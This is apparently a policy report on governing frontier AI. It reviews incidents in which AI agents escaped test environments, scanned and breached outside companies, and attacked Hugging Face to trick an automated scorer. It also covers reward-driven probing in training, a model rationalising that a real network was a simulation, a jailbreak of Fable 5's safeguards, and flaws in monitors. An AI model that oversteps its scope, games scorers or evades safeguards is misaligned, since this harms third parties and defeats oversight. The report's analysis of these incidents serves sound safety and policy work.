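| OpenAI, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | 8–13 July | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | April–July | Four runs, one company, several hundred rows of its data |
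| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | April–July | One run, harmful software on 15 systems, stolen credentials from one company |
| Anthropic, an internal research model | April–July | One run, about 9,000 systems scanned, one company breached |
| OpenAI, another model in training | September | One agent contacted an outside chatbot |

The evidence for Google and Meta is less specific. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, both contributed internal models to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. That report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The total includes fabricated results and attempts to cover tracks as well as escapes from test environments, so it doesn't show how many break-ins occurred at any one company.

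Agents therefore went beyond their limits repeatedly, and at more than one developer. To count as typical, these incidents would also need to have similar causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) offers a way to compare them by sorting causes into three groups: the system (how developers built and trained it), the context (such as the agent's instructions and tools), and cognition (how the agent understood its situation).

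| | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | Training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles | The models had safety training, but ran without the usual protections against misuse |
| **Context** | Many agents had impossible tasks and could reach one another through a shared server | Testers told the models they had no internet access, although they did |
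| **Cognition** | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway | Models mostly took real systems for part of the exercise |

The last row matters most for the remedy. Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have used the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. But the agents at OpenAI already understood that Hugging Face was out of scope. They joined mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. A rule requiring clear instructions would therefore have helped much more at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

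Other remedies look more widely useful. Sealing the environment would have prevented all these incidents, whatever the agents believed, and a monitor that checked the logs in real time could have shortened them. But monitors can fail, and not only at OpenAI. A METR researcher found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring systems during three weeks of attacking them. A general rule could require every developer to pay for such tests, even before anyone has established why agents misbehave.

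### How far the tests were to blame

All three of Anthropic's incidents took place in or through an environment belonging to one testing partner, Irregular, and depended on internet access that neither company knew about. Three rows of the table may therefore have one cause. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

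The law firm Lowenstein Sandler is similarly cautious, arguing in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. If the common factor turned out to be careless testing, a legislature could address it with a fairly ordinary rule about test environments and would have learned little about the models.

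OpenAI's tests had flaws too. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any of the other tasks. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

But the behaviour began before those tests. On 8 May an agent in training couldn't open some linked files it needed for a spreadsheet, so it tried to reach the internet by breaking into the server that supplied its software. OpenAI hadn't asked it to hack anything. The company later reviewed a training run that had helped produce the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and found that such probing had become more common as training went on. Some successful workarounds had earned a reward, which would tend to reinforce them.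 According to IAPS, media reports also suggest that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such incidents.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This seems right in OpenAI's case, because training had already made agents more likely to cheat before broken tests gave them a reason to. Anthropic's case is less clear, because most of its models' conduct fits a mistaken belief that everything was simulated, but Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real company and still continued.

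A later OpenAI experiment complicates both explanations. It found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has the instructions and software that accompany it in ChatGPT. This supports the view that the testing arrangements caused the problem. But these safeguards help only where developers use them, and developers deliberately remove some of them to find out what a model can do. A common remedy would also require OpenAI's instructions to have the same effect on Anthropic's models, which nobody has shown.

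The public record also depends heavily on who looked for incidents and who chose to publish them. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found six affected runs among the 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. When it published the findings, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

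Suppose a rival had the same number of runs and the same failure rate as Anthropic but reviewed only a tenth of its logs. It would expect to find 0.6 affected runs, and if the failures were independent, it would have about a 55% chance of finding none. The real chance would be higher because four of Anthropic's six affected runs came from the same test. A developer that has reported no incidents may therefore be safer, or it may have searched less thoroughly.

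Companies don't necessarily publish what they find, either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI's technical report partly confirms this, since by late May an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, on-call staff investigated similar activity during an ExploitGym run and advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. The people who saw these warning signs didn't connect them in time, even though they worked at the same company.

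Wijk and colleagues had far better access than the public, but OpenAI chose the period they covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the training incidents in May and anything later. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty snippets. The investigators said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they had noted. That is reassuring about the July attack, but it doesn't show how common such conduct was over the year.

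### The same conduct at different rates

In a more controlled comparison, reported by The Next Web in September 2026, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Without being asked, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its target through software the target relies on) against systems outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

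Both models did the same kind of thing, which is further evidence that the conduct isn't peculiar to ExploitGym or to Irregular's misconfigured machines. But Astra did it 4.6 times as often as Sol, so an official who assumed that Astra would behave like Sol would have underestimated how often it would do this.

These rates don't predict what customers would experience, because OpenAI's released version has safeguards that the tests left out. Models may also behave differently in a simulation than on a real network. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be wrong, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published the software. A model that suspects a test could therefore misbehave more often than it would in the real world, or less often in order to look well behaved.

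The figures from the Hugging Face attack don't support a similar comparison. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, with most of the rest coming from OpenAI's internal model. The rate at which Sol misbehaved also depends on how many of the agents it was running. If it was running 5% of them, it was about as active per agent as the internal model, but if it was running half, the internal model was about 19 times as active per agent.

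Anthropic's three models also behaved differently once they had evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 explained the evidence away, and the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped on its own. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of progress but warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled experiment. The models also faced different tasks, and the newest had already broken into a company before it stopped.

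OpenAI then released one model from its 6.1 generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, and held back another, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved Astra's October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A decision to ban or permit the whole generation would have either blocked a model that the company thought fit for release or allowed one that it didn't.

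This was a business decision based on OpenAI's own tests, so it is weaker evidence than AISI's comparison. OpenAI saw an important difference between the two models, but an outside reviewer might have held back both or neither, and cost or commercial timing may have influenced the choice.

A single rule can still cover models that differ in these ways. For example, a statute could prohibit developers from releasing any model that leaves its authorised scope in more than 1% of runs on a standard test. The same rule would apply to every developer, even if Sol passed and Astra failed.

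A model's rate is hard to regulate because it varies with the test conditions. At OpenAI, agents were more likely to join the message board when they had harder tasks and more room to reason, and the company's ordinary instructions made them far less likely to attack infrastructure. A developer that could choose the test conditions could get almost any model to pass. The statute, or more realistically a technical body under it, would have to set the tasks, the instructions and the time allowed, and change them once models could recognise the test.

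### What better incident data could decide

Biological misuse and cyberattacks directed by people look typical enough for a legislature to describe them and require a common test for each. But models differ in how much help they give and how tightly they should be restricted. Agents that break out of test environments also look typical enough for rules on isolation and monitoring. It is still unclear whether the tendency behind their conduct has a common cause, and so a common remedy in training.

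More reports like the current ones wouldn't settle this. The OECD's AI-generated entry on Anthropic's incidents attributes them to misconfigured test environments, much as Anthropic did. Anyone counting causes in such a database would largely be counting companies' own explanations. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a severity scale for loss of control that runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of the means of control. Such a scale would help sort incidents, but two incidents can reach the same level for entirely different reasons.

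*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that investigators have access to activity logs, system documentation, the system itself, and information about the agent's tools. It also cites aviation and healthcare, where formal reporting systems record near misses as well as accidents. For frontier AI, a near miss could be a run in which an agent found a way to escape and didn't use it. Reports should include the number of runs in which the agent had the opportunity to escape, because nobody can turn six incidents or a 5% share into a rate without that number.

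Some questions need experiments as well as records. Investigators could rerun the models from the Hugging Face attack with only solvable tasks, and Anthropic's models in a truly closed environment with clear limits on their targets. If the agents stopped trying to reach outside systems, a rule about test arrangements would probably be enough. If they kept trying, the cause would more likely lie in training. METR also proposes searching training data for similar incidents and, for a deeper investigation, removing parts of the data to see how the behaviour changes. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

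Investigators would then have to try the same change on different companies' models to find out whether one remedy works for all of them. If clearer instructions reduced attacks a hundredfold at OpenAI but only by half at Anthropic, a rule requiring those instructions would give false assurance. In that case, officials would do better to set a maximum attack rate and let each company decide how to meet it.

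Companies are unlikely to volunteer all of this, particularly to a body that also tests their rivals. Common Dreams reports that two experts, Arnold and Llerena, have proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack had OpenAI's consent. Such a body could also ask companies that had reported nothing how many of their logs they had read.

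## Can a rule written in advance pick out the dangerous systems?

Investigators would arrive only after something had gone wrong, even if they could read every company's logs. Before anyone has tested the models, a statute's drafters have to specify which developers have duties. They therefore rely on a proxy that they can measure early and that roughly correlates with the danger.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes what happens when a proxy stops serving its purpose. The name comes from technical AI safety, where "misspecification" means that a system doesn't do what its designers wanted. OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would score them by finishing the race quickly. The agent scored more by driving in circles and repeatedly collecting the same bonuses,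 while crashing into other boats.

Whether a rule covers too much or too little depends on its purpose. H. L. A. Hart's best-known example is a ban on vehicles in a park. If the ban is meant to protect visitors from diesel fumes, it covers too much, because it also keeps out electric cars, and if it is meant to prevent loud music, it covers too little, because people can still carry speakers in. Drafters usually accept some of both errors, as they do with a speed limit, but with a new technology the errors can grow quickly after the rule takes effect.

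### How supercomputers outgrew their definition

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers" to countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined supercomputers by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second (MTOPS). LawAI traces how the MTOPS threshold changed.

| Year | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
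| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

The threshold rose 436-fold in nine years, nearly doubling each year on average. Officials kept raising it because foreign manufacturers were selling ever faster computers. When the threshold was low, American exporters lost sales, but the rule didn't keep much computing power from anyone.

Then, in the late 1990s, people learned to link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Anyone could now build a machine above the limit from parts below it, wherever the limit was set. The government kept using MTOPS until 2006, when it adopted a different measure. By LawAI's count, the controls were badly misspecified for nearly seven years.

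Officials could replace an outdated number, but a new number couldn't fix the problem of clusters, because the speed of a single machine no longer indicated what a buyer could do. Compute thresholds for AI face both problems.

### How quickly a compute threshold erodes

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute thresholds are the most suitable initial filter, though an imperfect proxy for risk. Training computation correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. No other proposed measure had all these advantages.

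But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Suppose that a model needs 1e26 FLOP today to reach some dangerous capability, and that a legislature sets its threshold exactly there. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer needs only

1e26 / gᵗ FLOP.

| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Falls below 1e25 after |
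|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3e25 | 1.1e25 | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.7e25 | 2.8e24 | 15 months |
| 16 | 6.3e24 | 3.9e23 | 10 months |

The last column matters because the EU's threshold is 1e25 FLOP. Even if a legislature had started with a tenfold safety margin, the margin would have been gone in one to two years.

The same threshold also covers more and more developers. Chips deliver about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so more companies can afford a run of any given size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training computation at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year and that the largest runs have probably passed 1e26 FLOP. After two more years at that rate, the largest runs would be 25 times their present size. A regulator could then be busy with many fairly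 ordinary models above the threshold while a dangerous model below it went unreported.

### Where the three factors come from

The factor of 3 comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. The study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it found that the pre-training computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The study left out post-training, which has since become much more important.

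The factor of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training computation, F:

C = k log F + b.

Here k measures how much capability rises with computation, and b captures everything else, mainly better algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models, because the models within each family shared a training recipe and differed mainly in size. Their estimates of k averaged 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the computation needed falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9.

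The factor depends heavily on which model family k comes from. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The factor of 16 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on a benchmark index, the paper estimates the factor by which the least training computation used to reach that score fell each year. The median factor is 16 and a weighted average is about 60, but the factors for individual scores range from 2 to nearly 30,000. The paper's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

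In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic objected that such a wide spread made the method unreliable, and that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. But the critic disagreed much less about what would happen, and forecast that the computation needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold in the following year.

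These estimates also describe different developers. Ho and colleagues' factor of 6 is for models that set a new record for capability, while MIRI's factor of 16 is for developers catching up. Catching up is easier because a developer can copy known methods and train a small model on a stronger one's outputs (distillation). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training computation.

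For a threshold, the rate of catching up usually matters more, since the worry is how little compute someone needs to reproduce a dangerous capability once it exists. The first model with the capability will probably come from a very large training run, which the threshold covers, so regulators should get some warning. But the warning may be short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that frontier capabilities will be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

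The formula also assumes that g is the same for small and large runs, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that larger developers gain more from new algorithms. In one comparison, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3e16. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise describes progress so far as mostly favouring large runs. If that is right, small runs will become dangerous more slowly than the table suggests.

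But the experiments behind that comparison stopped at about 1e18 FLOP, a hundred million times below the threshold. *GATE* (2025), which models the economics of AI automation, raises the opposite possibility, that followers would gain the most if techniques such as distillation cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier.

*The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives its author's personal best guess that, with post-training included, the computation needed falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Over two years, it would fall 4-fold at the low end and 2,500-fold at the high end. A legislature can be fairly confident that its threshold will erode, but it can't know by how much.

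### When training computation stops tracking capability

Those estimates concern the number in the threshold, but the unit is also a problem, much as it was with clusters. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 scored higher in Ho and colleagues' estimates, by 2.65 to 2.09, a gap equal to about a year's progress at the frontier. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

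OpenAI reduced the computation used to train GPT-5 by scaling up post-training on a smaller model. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pre-training had it followed the pattern of earlier GPT models. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 probably wouldn't repeat the drop in computation, so GPT-5 is poor evidence that large runs no longer matter. It does show that ranking two leading models by computation can put them in the wrong order.

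*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains why this may happen more often. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, people usually assumed that pre-training took about 99% of a model's training computation. By mid-2025, observers estimated that post-training took 10% to 20%. Reinforcement learning can also add a lot of capability for relatively little computation, so a developer could improve a model substantially while barely changing its total training computation.

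A model can also gain capability after training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons before it answers and does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer, but the extra reasoning doesn't change the amount of computation used to train it. That amount also doesn't reflect how many copies are running. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each small model took less computation to train.

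A threshold that also counted computation at the time of use would lose its main advantage, because a developer can't know before training how long its future customers will let the model think. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also considers training much easier to restrain than use.

Even the training total depends on which computation counts. Suppose a developer uses 8e25 FLOP to train a model and another 3e25 to generate artificial examples for it to learn from. The model exceeds a threshold of 1e26 only if generating the examples counts, which brings the total to 1.1e26. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about runs that fail and restart, and about a new design that a covered model helped to invent. Legislators can settle each of these questions in a statute, but two states could easily settle them differently.

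### Revising the number

LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends treating a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny and providing a way to update it. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can amend the threshold without a new statute.

American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments, and wait 30 days after publishing the final version. They can sometimes issue an interim rule that takes effect at once and complete the procedure later. LawAI describes a case where this worked fairly well. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia redesigned two of its chips to stay within the limits and sold them there. The department's interim rule covering the redesigned chips took effect less than a week after it was announced, but the announcement came in October 2023, about a year after the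 original restrictions.

LawAI also suggests that a statute state its purpose, so that courts can interpret a proxy sensibly as it becomes outdated. It suggests that agencies regularly review whether a rule still works, but admits that they often treat such reviews as a formality.

The new risk is that the agency revises the threshold by the wrong amount. If it lowers the threshold by a factor of 3 each year while the true factor is 16, the threshold will be 28 times too high after two years. If it makes the opposite mistake, the threshold will be 28 times too low, and many developers of harmless models will have to comply. Lowering a threshold of 1e26 by a factor of 6 each year would bring it to 2.8e24 after two years, slightly below the scale of DeepSeek-V3. Companies would also lobby over every revision, and, as Fuller warned, people can't plan around rules that keep changing.

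### Testing for the capability itself

A capability threshold imposes duties based on what a model can do, such as completing a simulated attack, so gains in efficiency don't weaken it. A model that reaches the threshold with 1e23 FLOP is covered just like one that needed 1e26.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a bad test result triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one. This would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about the risks. *The Closing Window* adds that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, which makes it hard to translate a score into a level of danger.

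A trigger based on a model's overall capability score might also exempt a model that was unusually good at hacking but mediocre at everything else. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted. Lawmakers could set a separate threshold for each danger, but they would then need an agreed test for each one.

By the time developers can run the tests, the weights already exist, probably in many copies, and nobody can reliably prove that a developer has deleted them all. A capability threshold can still prevent a release, but it comes too late for a model that is dangerous as soon as someone inside the company runs it.

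A statute can reduce the incentive to avoid testing by requiring tests from everyone above some other threshold and using the results to decide what happens next. But that threshold would also have to be a proxy, probably computation or money.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would choose which developers to regulate based on their spending. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they present the figure as an illustration. American law already regulates many banks and insurers by characteristics such as size, because financial products change quickly and a bank's failures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

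A company also changes more slowly than its models. GPT-5's smaller training run would have made no difference under this rule, and nobody would have to decide whether a weekly update counts as a new model. The duties could cover the theft of algorithms, disloyal employees and models used only inside the company. They could also cover experiments, which used most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024, according to media reports cited by Epoch AI.

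A company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that such tricks would be obvious. Their reply seems right for the largest developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously a different objection, that small companies may eventually build dangerous models too. Suppose the first training run to reach a capability costs $300 million. Two years later, even without cheaper chips, a follower would need $33 million if efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, and only $1.2 million if it improves by a factor of 16. A company could spend either sum and stay far below $1 billion. They acknowledge that they have no very good answer for risks behind the frontier, though they think rules for the largest companies would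 still be necessary.

The definition of covered research could also have unintended effects. Nevada had to replace its 2011 law on driverless cars because its definition of an autonomous vehicle included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers work on models meant to show reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which could likewise cover more than intended.

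California and New York already use both computation and company size, but they measure size by revenue. A start-up that had raised $2 billion but had no revenue yet could train a frontier model and still avoid the main duties. A test based on spending would probably cover it.

### The pace of law and the pace of models

How much these errors matter depends on how quickly lawmakers can correct them. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends the EU's AI Act, in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. About eight months is quick for an EU statute, but if efficiency improves by a factor of 6 a year, a compute threshold becomes 3.4 times too high in that time.

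The Omnibus also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, some from August 2026 to December 2027 and others from August 2027 to August 2028. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, 60 days after ARC Prize published results for Opus 5. The 16-month delay for the first group of duties is about eight times as long.

This comparison is a little unfair to the law, because the postponed duties concern uses such as hiring, while the duties for general-purpose models were not postponed. A rule also needs to change only when its proxy no longer fits, not with every release. That might be once a year for a compute threshold and much less often for one based on spending. An agency with delegated powers could plausibly keep up, but a legislature that had to pass a new statute every time probably couldn't.

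### Whether individual agreements escape the problem

An individual agreement avoids much of the drift once it is in place. The invented agreement's halt at 2e26 FLOP is also a proxy, in this case for the point at which the model might become dangerous. But the parties can base it on that developer's earlier models, and it has to stay accurate for only 116 days. They can also choose a different measure for the next run.

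Before that, though, someone has to decide which runs need an agreement, and the same is true of permits. CAISI chose to negotiate with a handful of well-known companies that were willing to sign, which amounts to an informal version of regulation by company. This approach misses the same developers, including the follower with $1.2 million, and companies have no published description they can use to check whether they are covered.

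If a threshold covers a run needlessly, the official who examines the run can correct the mistake, but nobody examines a run that the threshold missed. This is a good reason to set the threshold low and make the first duty easy to meet. A government could ask for a two-page notice from anyone planning a run above 1e24 FLOP, then negotiate only with the developers whose plans seemed to pose serious risks. Even so, a capability that took 1e26 FLOP to reach at the start would take less than 1e24 after about 50 months if efficiency improved by a factor of 3 a year, 31 months at a factor of 6, and 20 months at a factor of 16. From then on, officials would have to learn of such runs in some other way, for instance from the cloud companies that rent out the chips.

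## Can case-by-case decisions be timely and consistent?

Once officials know about a worrying model, they have to decide what to do before it causes harm, and they have to treat similar models alike. The United States government made such a decision in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that the company had released three days earlier. Officials acted much faster than a legislature or a court could have, but critics who disagree about most other things objected to how they did it.

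### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order on voluntary testing. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

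The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models. But it leaves departments' existing powers under other laws intact, and it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A developer could therefore cooperate fully with the voluntary tests and still receive a compulsory order under, for example, export law.

On the day of the order, OpenAI called for a stricter system with mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The article points out that such tests would also favour large, well-funded companies.

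### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave a small group of cybersecurity partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model this capable, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

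At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to sources quoted in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans.

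The government's reasons came out mainly through the press. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large American banks planned to use it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that an unnamed White House official, speaking to Politico, called the controls "a last resort" after officials had spent hours pleading for Anthropic's cooperation. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return to general release as soon as possible.

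Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. In later tests, at least eight other models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. In an open letter, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point about the model's capabilities.

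These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples were not dangerous in themselves, but they don't settle whether the government was right to worry on 12 June. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 differs from it only in its safeguards. An official who heard that somebody had bypassed those safeguards could not know what else the bypass would allow. Anthropic could reply that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, but the model had been public for only three days.

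The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive.

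In return, Anthropic agreed to address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose restrictions if the company failed, according to DW. The case started as an individual decision and ended much like an individual agreement, except that Anthropic had to bargain while its best product was off the market.

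Even the official explanation for lifting the controls left unclear how strong another developer's safeguards would have to be. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's letter as referring to reduced "diversion risks", an export-control term for goods reaching the wrong people. Lutnick also wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

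### What the critics want instead

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government probably needs to oversee truly dangerous models. It criticizes officials for acting after release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds, under a law meant for something else. It calls for a new statutory authority for regulating AI. Anthropic takes a similar position, supporting a government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process.

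The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes approval regimes for AI because it expects that companies would capture the regulator and that politicians would punish companies they dislike. But it thinks the White House's informal system is in some ways worse than the formal licensing of drugs, where regulators must give technical reasons and companies can appeal. It wants Congress to limit any intervention to significant risks and to put checks on the officials responsible.

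Cato also argues that companies refusing voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable 5 case is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the government before the launch. It does show that taking part in tests gives a company little protection.

Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the deeper problem is the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, he argues that without one, officials have to stretch export controls and similar powers to cover cases they don't fit. He also worries that foreign customers who can lose access at any moment will turn to Chinese models. He doesn't propose a particular statute.

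Froman lists other explanations for the directive. Some people believed Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. Others saw the directive as part of a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Claude. That dispute had led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. Because the government published no findings, outsiders could not rule out either explanation.

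The most detailed proposal comes from the Atlantic Council, which would have the executive act first and Congress follow with a statute. It would require:

- public criteria for restricting a released model, with a notice period and a way to appeal
- a division of work in which CAISI reviews models and the export-control bureau can restrict one only on CAISI's written finding
- a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before any emergency suspension, which congressional committees would receive within 48 hours
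- expiry of emergency orders after 30 days, unless new evidence justifies renewal

The written finding would probably have made the biggest difference, since Anthropic could have answered it on the first day. The 30-day expiry wouldn't have shortened the suspension, which lasted 19 days. The requirement of ongoing harm seems too strict for the worst dangers. If testers found that a released model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, officials should be able to suspend it before anyone tried. Requiring a finding of serious and imminent risk would still make them set out their evidence.

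### The framework nobody outside could read

The government handled the next models more gently. It told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), and OpenAI launched the model on 9 July. Later that month Google reported that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The outcomes were a compulsory suspension for the first company, a delayed rollout for OpenAI and an apparently uneventful preview for Google. The models may have differed enough to justify the different treatment, but only people with access to the government's tests can check.

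The voluntary framework that the June order required could have explained such differences. A White House official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that it had been finalised by 3 August. Officials discussed it with companies the next day but did not plan to publish it. In Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

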